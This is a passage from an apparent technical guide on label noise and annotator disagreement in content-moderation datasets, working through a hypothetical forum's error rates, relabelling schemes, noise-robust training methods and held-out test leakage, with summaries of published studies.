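The opening example showed that a 1% slip rate can make half of the "violating" labels wrong. Real annotators probably also miss a good number of violations. If the forum's annotators miss 20% and wrongly mark 1% of clean comments, its 50,000 training comments will look like this:

| | Labelled violating | Labelled not violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
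| Truly violating | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly not violating | 495 | 49,005 | 49,500 |
| Total | 895 | 49,105 | 50,000 |

About 55% of the "violating" labels are wrong (495 of 895), although 98.8% of all the labels are right.

These labels also distort testing. A perfect classifier would flag only the 500 true violations, but only 400 of them are labeled "violating", so its measured precision would be 80%. The 495 clean comments mislabeled "violating" would count as misses, so its measured recall would be 400 of 895, or 45%. The forum's actual classifier has a true precision of 45% and a true recall of 80%, but it would score about 36% on both if its errors were independent of the annotators'. A developer who trusted those scores might spend months improving the model when the test labels were the larger problem.

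The usual remedy is to collect three labels per comment and take the majority. An annotator catches a violation with probability 0.8, so at least two of three catch it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The probability that at least two wrongly mark a clean comment is 0.0003. The share of "violating" labels that are wrong falls to about 3%, but the forum pays for 150,000 labels, three times as many as with one label per comment.

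A cheaper scheme collects one label per comment and asks two more annotators only about those marked as violating:

| Scheme | Labels paid for | Violations labelled correctly | Clean comments labelled violating | Wrong share of "violating" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per comment | 50,000 | 400 | 495 | 55% |
| Three labels, majority vote | 150,000 | 448 | 15 | 3.2% |
| One label, two more if marked | 51,790 | 384 | 10 | 2.5% |

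The cheap scheme removes almost all the wrongly marked comments for under 4% more labels, but it never rechecks the violations that the first annotator missed. It would suit a forum that mainly wants correctly labelled examples of violations. It is a poor choice for measuring recall, because 116 of the 500 violations end up labelled as clean.

Tonneau and colleagues took the opposite approach in their audit. Three people labelled every tweet, and the first author then checked each tweet that at least one of them had labelled hateful. On the forum's figures, this check would cover about 1,970 comments and include 496 of the 500 violations. It also lets one person decide every case where annotators differ, so any systematic error in how that person reads the policy enters the final labels.

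These calculations assume that annotators make errors independently, but often they don't. A sarcastic comment that misleads one annotator is likely to mislead the next. In the extreme case, all three annotators mark the same 495 clean comments as violating. Majority vote then keeps every one of those errors, and even with 448 violations labelled correctly, 52% of the "violating" labels are wrong. A classifier trained on these labels may learn the shared mistake, which will be scored as correct in a test on labels from the same team.

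Majority voting doesn't resolve real disagreement. If 60% of the forum's annotators think a comment breaks the rule, a random panel of three will reach the opposite decision about 35% of the time, so the label depends partly on which annotators are chosen.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Majority voting treats every minority label as a mistake. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to remove accidental errors while keeping differences of opinion in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021). They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The flip rate, *p*, is the chance that a given label differs from the annotator's primary label.

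Estimating how often annotators disagree with themselves requires some of them to label the same items twice. Gordon and colleagues used Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, which contains 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 annotators each. It also contains 100,696 repeat labels, of the kind that crowdsourcing projects collect to check whether workers are paying attention. The self-disagreement rate, *r*, is the share of repeats on which an annotator changes their answer. People change their answers more often on borderline comments, so the researchers divided comments into 20 bands by the share of annotators who had called them toxic, and computed *r* for each band.

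They then converted *r* into *p*. Two labels from one person match if both are the primary label, which has probability (1 − *p*)², or if both are flips, which has probability *p*². In all other cases they differ, so

*r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had labeled "toxic", *r* was 0.291, which makes *p* about 0.177. More than one in six labels on these comments therefore differed from the annotator's usual label.

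The flip rate then corrects the vote. Let *s* be the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic". The share who say "toxic" on any one occasion, *v*, is made up of those who hold that view and don't flip plus those who hold the other view and do, or *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*. Rearranging,

*s* = (*v* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

A comment with six "toxic" votes and four "not toxic" votes has *v* = 0.6, so *s* is 0.423 / 0.647, or about 0.65. The corrected vote is 0.65 to 0.35. The correction always shifts the vote towards the majority. If it would push the minority's share below zero, the method sets that share to zero.

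For the same example, the paper prints 0.54 and 0.28 and describes the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. Those figures don't follow from its formula, because they are 0.65 and 0.35 with an extra multiplication by 1 − *p*. The mistake leaves the ratio between the two labels unchanged, so it would make little difference to the scores beyond giving contested comments slightly less weight.

In the last step, the researchers drew ten labels for each comment at random from its corrected shares and used them as a new test set. They then scored an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. On the 6-to-4 comment, this classifier agrees with only 65% of annotators, and no classifier that gives a single answer can agree with more. The ideal classifier's overall score is the performance ceiling for the task. By construction, the classifier scores 100% against ordinary majority-vote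 labels.

| Task | Measure | Against all raw labels | After correcting for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Precision | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Recall | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
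| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The ceiling stays high for tasks with fairly clear answers but not for contested ones. Gordon and colleagues also tested a popular 2021 model from a public competition on the Jigsaw data. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 against majority-vote labels and 0.726 against the corrected ones, just below the ceiling of 0.734. By the corrected measure, better engineering could hardly have improved the model.

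Recall has a low ceiling in large part because toxic comments are rare. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, 70% of people find five toxic and 3% of people find each of the other 95 toxic. The ideal classifier flags only the five. With one rater per comment, those five would receive an average of 3.5 toxic labels in total and the other 95 would receive 2.85, so recall is only 55%. If half of that 3% were slips that the correction had failed to remove, the true figure would be 71%. Small errors in the flip rate can therefore change the ceiling substantially for rare categories.

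### How far to trust the correction

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times. They took each such annotator's most frequent answer as the true primary label and scored the ideal classifier against those answers. The correction brought the classifier's accuracy 27.4% closer to this score, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer. The estimated flip rate, 0.112, was near the observed 0.101.

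The correction helped, but it removed only about a quarter to a third of the error. The remaining noise lowers the estimated ceiling, so the true ceiling for Jigsaw's data may be somewhat above 0.73. The method's second way of estimating flips, used when a dataset has no repeat labels, also gives a higher ceiling. The researchers predict each person's labels from the pattern of everyone else's and treat the prediction errors as flips. On the Jigsaw data, this raised the average flip rate from 0.122 to 0.163, the ceiling on ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 and the ceiling on recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The ceiling is far below 1 under either estimate, but its exact height depends on which one is used.

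The paper explicitly assumes that comments in one band have similar flip rates, that an annotator's primary label does not change during the project, and that the annotators resemble the people affected by the classifier's decisions. An undecided annotator might accept either answer, but the method gives credit only for the primary label. It also gives each annotator one vote, which the researchers acknowledge puts minority groups at a disadvantage.

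For the forum, the grouping into bands would matter most. Its annotators flip the label on 20% of violations and 1% of clean comments. If they relabelled a random sample, nearly all the comments would be clean, so the overall flip rate would be about 1.2% and the forum would conclude that its labels were excellent. It would learn far more by having them relabel the 895 comments marked as violating, because they would mark only about 36% of those again if all the errors are slips.

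Relabelling can't detect systematic errors, though. The annotator who thinks that the rule protects cyclists has a flip rate of zero on insults to cyclists, so the deconvolution treats the misreading as a sincere opinion. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends self-consistency checks alongside agreement statistics because people should at least agree with themselves on a subjective task. The forum would need a third check, against a gold set, which is a small collection of comments carefully labelled by the people who wrote the rule. Errors that repeat on the gold set are systematic, and retraining the annotators may fix them.

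### Later ways of separating noise from opinion

One weakness of the deconvolution is that it treats annotators as interchangeable. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead divides them into groups, for example by age or gender. Its statistical model assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that each annotator either gives the group's label or answers carelessly. The model jointly estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's carelessness. A label that differs from the majority then counts as real disagreement if the annotator's group tends to share it, and as noise otherwise.

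In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority of annotators, majority voting recovered the majority's labels well but did worse on the minority's as the two groups diverged. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels but needed a lot of data when a group was small. With 30% of annotators in the minority, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's labels, but with 10% in the minority, 15 labels per item were not enough.

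Results on real labels were mixed. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's output predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than those trained on ordinary labels, except when people were grouped by race. For offensiveness, the task closest to moderation, Ivey and colleagues found no significant difference. They think people disagreed about offensiveness for reasons that demographic groups don't capture, such as whether a swear word in a compliment counts. Disagreements on a forum may therefore not follow demographic lines.

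Other researchers have changed the scoring. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the 2025 edition of the Learning with Disagreements competition, in which systems had to predict either the share of annotators choosing each label or the label each individual would choose. The organisers scored the first task by the total distance between the predicted and actual shares. A system that predicts an 80-to-20 split when the actual split is 60 to 40 is off by 0.2 on each label, or 0.4 in total.

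The three best systems all predicted individuals' labels first and derived the shares from those predictions. But on irony, the best error rate for individuals' labels was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, an advantage that a platform's classifier might lack. The 2025 tasks covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, while the 2023 edition included hate speech.

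*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) combines the two kinds of scoring for content moderation. It uses Krippendorff's alpha to split the test items into agreed and disputed ones, scores models on the agreed items in the usual way, and compares predicted with actual shares on the disputed items. This avoids marking a model wrong for matching two annotators out of five, but still penalises it for missing a plain threat.

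### The ceiling under one written rule

Jigsaw's ceiling of 0.73 measures how closely a single decision can match many people's opinions. A platform that enforces one written rule may not be trying to match them. *CoPE* (2025) explains that large platforms write their rules for frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes and mostly forbid reviewers to use discretion. For such a platform, an annotator who labels the cyclist comment hateful has made an error, even if the label is sincere. Gordon and colleagues would count the same label as an opinion that the classifier failed to match.

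Most of the disagreement that Röttger and colleagues saw under a short definition disappeared under detailed guidelines, so a ceiling calculated from labels made under the short definition would be too low for a platform with good guidelines. *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (Stanford HAI, 2021) reports Gordon's objection that with more precise definitions, annotators may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That is a serious objection if the forum wants to know what its members think, but if it wants its rule applied, it is asking annotators to set their own views aside.

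Written rules have not removed disagreement, however. The annotators in the Twitter audit had training and a written policy, but their overall kappa was only 0.50. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which moderators of one Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people chose the better of two AI models' decisions under the written policy of Bluesky, a social network. Their kappa was 0.27, but the researchers had picked cases on which the models disagreed, so these were probably among the hardest.

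In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, tried to measure how much of this disagreement comes from the rules themselves. They examined more than 193,000 moderation decisions by an AI model, using a second model to check whether Reddit's rules could support each decision and whether they could also support the opposite one. In a random sample, the first model's F1 against human moderators' decisions was 46%, but the second model judged 92% of the first model's decisions defensible. About 80% of the first model's apparent misses, where it approved content that moderators removed, were defensible under the written rules.

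They then checked 37,286 decisions from the AskReddit community three times, each time with a fuller version of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, the checking model classified 18.2% of decisions as ones that could have gone either way. Brief descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions and examples cut it to 7.4%. Among removals, the figure fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. Only the rule text changed between runs, so this is good evidence that much apparent disagreement comes from vague rules.

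The 80% figure is weaker, and some of the "defensible" misses were probably real misses. An AI model decided what counted as defensible, and an approval is easy to defend because it only requires that no rule clearly forbids the comment. Moderators may also have known things about a thread or a user that the rules don't mention. O'Herlihy and Català compared the model with human judgement on only 30 cases, rated by 121 people, and found a correlation of 0.66.

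The popular-opinion ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a platform that enforces its own written rule, but a smaller ceiling remains wherever the rule allows two answers. Slips and systematic errors in the test labels lower a classifier's measured score but not its real performance, and better labels will recover the difference. Better labeling can't do this where the rule is ambiguous, because those comments have no correct label until somebody decides how the rule applies to them.

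If the forum's rule were as clear as AskReddit's full text, and about 10% of its 10,000 daily violations were still arguable, it would have about 1,000 arguable violations a day. A classifier that caught 8,000 violations and let all the arguable ones through would have a recall of 80% if the test labels counted the arguable comments as violations, and 89% if they did not.

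## Training on noisy labels

The forum will have to train on some wrong labels, because removing every error would cost too much. Training averages out many of these errors. Suppose one insult appears in 50 violating training comments. Annotators who miss 20% of violations will still mark about 40 of the comments as violating, so the model learns that the insult usually breaks the rule. When a phrase appears in only one comment, the model has only that comment's label to learn from, and 55% of the forum's "violating" labels are wrong.

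### What random flips cost

In the simplest kind of noise, every label has the same chance *q* of flipping, whatever the comment says. Take a group of comments that look alike to the model, and let *η* be the share that truly break the rule. The share that annotators mark as violating is then

(1 − *q*)*η* + *q*(1 − *η*) = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*η*.

If 80% of the group are violations and 20% of labels flip, annotators will mark 68% of the group as violations. The majority label stays the same, as it does for any flip rate *q* below one half. But the share's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*, so the model needs more examples to detect the majority.

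Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, bound how many more mistakes a trained classifier makes than the best possible one. For random flips, their bound is proportional to 1/((1 − 2*q*)√*n*), where *n* is the number of labels, if small logarithmic terms are ignored. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes 1/(1 − 2*q*)² times as many labels:

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean labels | To match 50,000 clean labels |
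|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 78,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 139,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 313,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 1,250,000 |

These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so a real classifier may lose less. They also suggest that relabelling is an inefficient way to improve training data if flips are random. With a 20% flip rate, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. The forum would need about 80,000 comments labelled three times each, or 239,000 labels, to match 139,000 comments labelled once. This doesn't apply when violations are rare, because rechecking only the comments marked as violating then takes few labels and removes most of the errors.

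### Flips that depend on the class or the wording

The forum's annotators miss 20% of violations but wrongly mark only 1% of clean comments, so the chance that a label is wrong depends on the true label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses how this affects a classifier. Let *α* be the chance that annotators miss a violation and *β* the chance that they mark a clean comment. If a share *η* of a group's comments are violations, annotators mark a share *β* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*η* of the group, which is 0.01 + 0.79*η* on the forum.

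That share reaches one half only when 62% of the group are real violations, so a classifier that fits these labels perfectly and flags anything scoring above 0.5 will let through comments with a 50% to 62% chance of breaking the rule. More labels of the same quality will not help, because the model will only fit the wrong boundary more precisely.

Moving the threshold helps because the marked share always rises with the true share, so the noisy labels still rank comments in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particle signals, points out that the only difficulty left is finding the threshold. For the forum, a true share of 50% corresponds to a threshold of 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.5, or 0.405. If the forum chooses its threshold by testing on a gold set, it will make this correction without calculating anything.

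Changing the threshold can't correct labeling errors that depend on a comment's wording. Suppose 0.5% of the forum's comments contain a friendly greeting in a dialect that most annotators don't speak, and annotators mistake it for a slur 60% of the time. The 50,000 training comments would include 250 with the greeting, 150 of them marked as violating. The model would learn that the greeting usually breaks the rule and flag about 5,000 more innocent comments a day. Adding these to the 9,900 wrong flags in the running example would lower precision from 45% to 35%. With ten times as much training data, annotators would mislabel 1,500 of the 2,500 comments with the greeting, and the model would learn the same thing.

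Identity terms cause a similar problem. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained toxicity classifiers on Civil Comments in several ways and tested them on pairs of harmless comments, only one of which mentioned an identity group. An unbiased model would score the comment mentioning the group as more toxic half the time, but all of theirs did so about 68% of the time. This is probably partly because comments mentioning some groups are more often toxic in the data, and models tend to exaggerate the link.

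Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on noisy labels can reliably remove this kind of error without further assumptions. They conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly the best general strategy. They also set a record on a benchmark of crowd-labeled photographs by fitting a linear classifier, without noise correction, to features from a pretrained model. Doing better requires extra information, such as known flip rates, a few clean labels or a record of who gave which label.

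### Correcting the loss with estimated flip rates

During training, a model adjusts its parameters to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is large when its score is far from the label. If the builder knows the flip rates, they can change the loss to allow for them. Let *L*(violating) and *L*(clean) be the ordinary losses for the model's score under each label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss for a comment marked "violating" with

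((1 − *β*) × *L*(violating) − *α* × *L*(clean)) / (1 − *α* − *β*),

and use the mirror image for a comment marked "clean". With the forum's rates, a "violating" label contributes 1.25 × *L*(violating) − 0.25 × *L*(clean). Averaged over the annotators' random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true labels would have given. Alternatively, the builder can keep the ordinary loss and give "violating" labels about 1.5 times the weight of "clean" ones, which has the same effect as moving the threshold to 0.405.

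Even with a corrected loss, a classifier needs more data when its training labels are noisy. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 examples, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy when 20% of labels were flipped and 57% when 40% were. Always guessing the more common class would have been 56% accurate.

The method also needs good estimates of the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues found that moderately wrong rates did little harm, but the rarer class made up at least 29% of every dataset they used for that test. The forum has far less room for error because only 500 of its 50,000 comments are true violations. Annotators marked 895 comments, or 1.79%. If the forum estimates *β* as 0.5% instead of 1%, it will calculate about 810 true violations. If it estimates 1.5%, it will calculate about 185. To measure *β* to within about 0.1 percentage points, the forum would need careful second labels on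 roughly 10,000 clean comments.

Nanda and colleagues also had trouble with this correction. They estimated that 5% of non-toxic labels and 40% of toxic ones were wrong, though they considered the 40% a noisy estimate because few comments were clearly toxic. Their correction changed the model's output before comparing it with a noisy label, so that an output of 0% counted as 5%. This removed much of the penalty for extreme confidence, and the model learned to give scores much closer to zero, which could no longer be read as probabilities.

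### Looking for suspect labels

Confident learning tries to find individual wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that the forum could follow like this:

1. Split the 50,000 comments into five parts. Train a model on four parts and score the fifth, then repeat until every comment has a score from a model that never saw its label.
2. Find the average "violating" score among comments marked as violating, say 0.40, and the average "clean" score among comments marked as clean, say 0.99. These averages are the thresholds.
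3. List every comment marked as clean whose "violating" score is at least 0.40, and every comment marked as violating whose "clean" score is at least 0.99.
4. Estimate from these counts how often each kind of error occurs, remove the suspect comments and retrain, giving more weight to the class that lost more examples.

Separate thresholds are useful because a model trained on few violations rarely gives any comment a high "violating" score, so a single threshold of 0.5 would miss many violations that annotators overlooked.

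The procedure assumes that label flips depend only on the true class, and it can do harm when they don't. The model would give the dialect greeting a "violating" score of about 0.6, since annotators marked 60% of those comments as violating. The 100 greetings that annotators correctly left unmarked would score above the 0.40 threshold and be listed as suspects. The 150 wrong labels would not be listed, because their "clean" score of 0.4 is far below the 0.99 threshold. Removing the suspects would leave only wrong labels for the greeting.

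Confident learning can also miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares it with a manual review of 40,000 scanned documents, in which 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated the error rate at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Listing every document where the model's prediction differed from the label found 24% to 38% of them, but about half or more of the listed documents had correct labels.

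These were document images with many categories, so the figures may not carry over to comments. In an experiment on text, *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that a different repair method raised a news classifier's accuracy from 71.2% to 75.5%. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) introduces a check of an already trained image model that took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, compared with 23 minutes of computing for confident learning. The check was also better at finding wrong labels when the noise was asymmetric.

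These methods tend to treat disputed comments as errors. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained models on majority labels from three collections of offensive or hateful posts. The models were less confident about a post's label when annotators had disagreed about it (agreement and confidence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45). *VariErr NLI* (2024), which introduces a dataset for telling errors from legitimate variation, notes that researchers lack a sound way to do this. The forum should therefore have people recheck the suspect labels instead of deleting them automatically.

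### A small clean set after a large noisy one

The forum could also label most comments cheaply and a few carefully, train on everything, and then continue training on the careful labels alone. Builders call this last step fine-tuning. Nanda and colleagues tested it with 46,232 clean labels, which were the original human ones from Civil Comments, and 878,620 noisy labels, which came from neural networks trained to imitate them. All the ROC AUC figures below are against clean labels:

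| Training | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Clean labels only | 0.942 to 0.943 |
| All labels, ignoring which are noisy | 0.942 to 0.943 |
| All labels, with separate outputs for clean and noisy | 0.947 |
| Any method using all labels, then fine-tuning on clean ones | 0.949 |

Fine-tuning worked best, but it raised ROC AUC by less than 0.01 over training on the 46,232 clean labels alone. Those clean labels did as well alone as they did mixed with 19 times as many noisy ones. When the researchers raised the accuracy of the noisy labels from 95% to 95.5%, the advantage of fine-tuning over ignoring the noise shrank from 0.006 to 0.001.

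Fine-tuning did not remove the identity bias. The models trained only on clean labels were slightly less biased than the others, but every model stayed close to 68%. The clean labels came from ordinary crowdworkers and may have carried some of the bias. The noisy labels came from neural networks, whose mistakes may differ from those of hurried annotators.

If the forum relabelled a random 5% of its comments, the clean set would contain only about 25 violations. It should instead relabel comments that an annotator marked or a model scored highly, plus a random sample of the rest. This fine-tuning set would contain far more violations than real traffic, so the forum should then set the threshold on a separate random gold set.

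### Soft labels and one output per annotator

A soft label keeps the split between annotators that a majority vote discards, so the model learns to predict 0.67 for a comment that two of three annotators marked.

Soft labels are a good choice when annotators disagree because their opinions differ, but they give the model the wrong targets when the disagreement comes from mistakes. With the forum's error rates and three annotators per comment, about 1,500 of its 50,000 comments would receive exactly one "violating" vote. Only 3% of those would be real violations, but their soft label would be 0.33. Roughly 200 comments would receive two votes, and 93% of those would be violations, but their soft label would be only 0.67.

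Builders can also give the model one output per annotator. The outputs share most of the network, each learns from one annotator's labels, and the system averages the outputs to make a decision.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a widely used language model, and tested them separately on posts with unanimous and split votes. About half of the posts had split votes.

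| Version | All posts | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Disputed posts labelled offensive | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy was 69%, but it dropped by about 22 points on disputed posts, and soft labels did not reduce that drop. The version with one output per annotator did worst on these posts, but it was also less confident when it was wrong. A forum could use that lower confidence to flag such comments for human review.

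Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether the splits came from careless reading by comparing the words that crowdworkers had highlighted to justify their labels. On posts where annotators split between hateful and offensive, 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. This suggests that they read the post the same way but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change how people label, for example by using a scale of harm from 1 to 5, and that changing the training can't solve the problem.

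Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It scored every model against a single label per post, so a model got no extra credit for correctly predicting a two-to-one split. Some of those labels would also have been different with another three crowdworkers. The majority-label model gave the same label as an outvoted annotator on 29% of disputed posts, and the test counted those answers as errors. Averaging the annotators' outputs probably also hid minority views that the individual outputs had captured, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

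Models predict an annotator's judgements better when they are given information about that annotator. Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022), in *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, predicted individual annotators' judgements of aggression in Wikipedia comments. Their best personalised model had an average F1 of 81.9 across the two classes, against 72.6 for a model that gave everyone the same answer. Some of that gap came from fine-tuning the underlying language model, which was done only for the best model. A personalised model without fine-tuning scored 79.5. The annotators had labelled 337 comments each on average.

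Anand and colleagues found that a similar model performed poorly on a collection where each annotator had labelled fewer than 20 posts. It confidently learned only one of the competing labels for more than three-quarters of the disputed posts. A forum that hires many occasional annotators would have the same problem.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

A prediction that 40% of people would object doesn't show which people would object. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that disagreement about hate speech can reflect systematic differences of opinion. If a remark insults women and most annotators are men, the majority vote may go against the judgment of the women insulted.

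In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the person running the classifier explicitly chooses whose judgments it follows. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment, using the text, the annotator's past labels and group characteristics such as gender and race. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with three members from each of four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with many random juries of the same composition so that one unusual jury doesn't decide the outcome.

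Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's annotators would have provided. Using these juries changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05.

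The jurors are simulated, so the accuracy of the predictions is limited by the data on the real annotators. If a group has only a few annotators, the jury will repeat those few people's views. The method also needs personal data, which is often sensitive or unavailable (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024, *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*). People from the same group can also disagree.

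Jury learning suits a community that has decided whose view of harassment should count. It is harder to justify for a forum that wants everyone to apply one written rule, because the jury's opinions would replace the rule. The forum could still use jury learning to find comments where the jury's verdict differs from the rule's, and then reconsider the rule.

### Keeping or discarding disputed comments

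The simplest way to handle disagreement is to train only on comments whose annotators agreed. A two-to-one label may be partly due to chance, and a model trained on many such labels learns an arbitrary boundary. Discarding these comments leaves fewer wrong labels and makes training easier.

Discarding the comments that annotators disagree on removes a large share of the violations. If three annotators label all 50,000 forum comments, they will split on about 1,710, or 3.4%. But 240 of those are among the 500 real violations, so discarding all the split comments would remove nearly half of the examples most needed for training. Most of the lost violations would probably be subtle ones, because annotators tend to agree about slurs and threats.

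Discarding examples on which annotators disagree can also make a systematic error worse. With three annotators, a majority vote would wrongly mark 65% of the dialect greetings as violating. Among the greetings on which all three agreed, 77% would be wrongly marked.

*Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) measured the effect on 11,021 Turkish tweets. Three annotators labelled each tweet and could choose several categories, so some votes ended in ties. The table gives average F1 across the "hate" and "no hate" classes, first on test tweets that all three annotators agreed on, then on a test set that also included disputed tweets with a clear majority.

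| Training tweets | Full agreement | Agreed and clear majority |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with full agreement | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Also those with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All, with ties settled leniently | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| All, with ties settled strictly | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| All, with ties settled at random | 84.1 | 81.4 |

The model trained only on agreed tweets scored well on easy tweets but lost 15 points on the more realistic test set. Adding the disputed tweets with a clear majority recovered 10 of those points. How the researchers settled ties affected the realistic test score much less.

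The benefit was far smaller in a second experiment, where models predicted how hateful a tweet was on a scale from 0 to 10. Training on all the tweets gave an F1 of 78.4 on the full test set, against 77.9 for training only on tweets the annotators agreed on. The ten-point gain may therefore depend on the task. The test labels were also majority votes, which favours models trained on majority votes.

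For a forum that enforces one written rule, the best use of the 1,710 split comments is to send them to the people who wrote the rule. This adds about three decisions per 100 comments and recovers most of the 240 violations. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) warn in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* that settling disputes by expert opinion can silence minority views just as majority voting can, so the deciding group should include people who know the communities the comments concern.

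If the forum can't afford that, soft labels are a reasonable substitute for comments that remain arguable. Villate-Castillo and colleagues suggest also using the disagreement to decide which comments a person reviews. Their model predicts both toxicity and how much annotators would disagree, and moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. This requires reliable measurements of disagreement, and the paper cites advice to collect at least 12 to 15 labels per item, which the forum could afford only for a small sample.

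The forum should keep disputed comments in the test set, however it handles them in training. In the Turkish experiment, the model that scored an F1 of 73 on the wider set would have scored 88 if tested only on tweets the annotators agreed on.

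## Testing the classifier on data from elsewhere

So far the forum has tested its classifier on comments from the same place as its training data. Builders usually do this by labelling one collection, training on most of it and testing on a random slice they kept back, called a held-out test set. The score on that slice is a good estimate of how the model will do on more of the same collection, but a poor estimate of how it will do on other data. The forum will often need an estimate for other data. It might adopt a classifier that another organisation trained, open a section for video gamers, or add public data to its own because its 50,000 comments contain only about 500 violations.

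### Why a held-out slice is too easy

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two models that had reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on Talat and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. One team had mistakenly used the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets, to learn the numerical representations of words that its classifier relied on. The other had copied tweets from the rarer classes to balance the data before splitting it, so copies of one tweet could land in both the training set and the test set. After correcting these mistakes, the paper found that F1 fell below 0.80. On HatEval, a separate collection of tweets about immigrants and women, it fell below 0.50.

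Even the corrected score was inflated. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets, so a model could do well by recognising their habits and favourite subjects. When Arango and colleagues tested on users who did not appear in the training data, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) dropped below 0.44 on the same dataset.

Search keywords cause a similar problem. Davidson's team found its tweets by searching for words from a hate speech lexicon. Seemann and colleagues listed the 15 most frequent terms in the tweets labelled offensive or hateful, and eight of them were abusive words. A model that only looks for those words will do well on held-out tweets, because they came from the same search, but it will miss politely worded hostility on a site where the data was collected without keywords.

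The test labels also come from the same annotators and the same definition, so any mistake that the annotators share counts as correct.

The forum's own held-out comments remain useful. They are a random sample of its traffic, so they fairly test how the classifier will handle that traffic for now, as far as the labels are right. The forum should still put all of each user's comments on the same side of the split.

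### What can differ between two datasets

Let *x* be a comment and *y* its label. The chance of meeting a particular comment with a particular label is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

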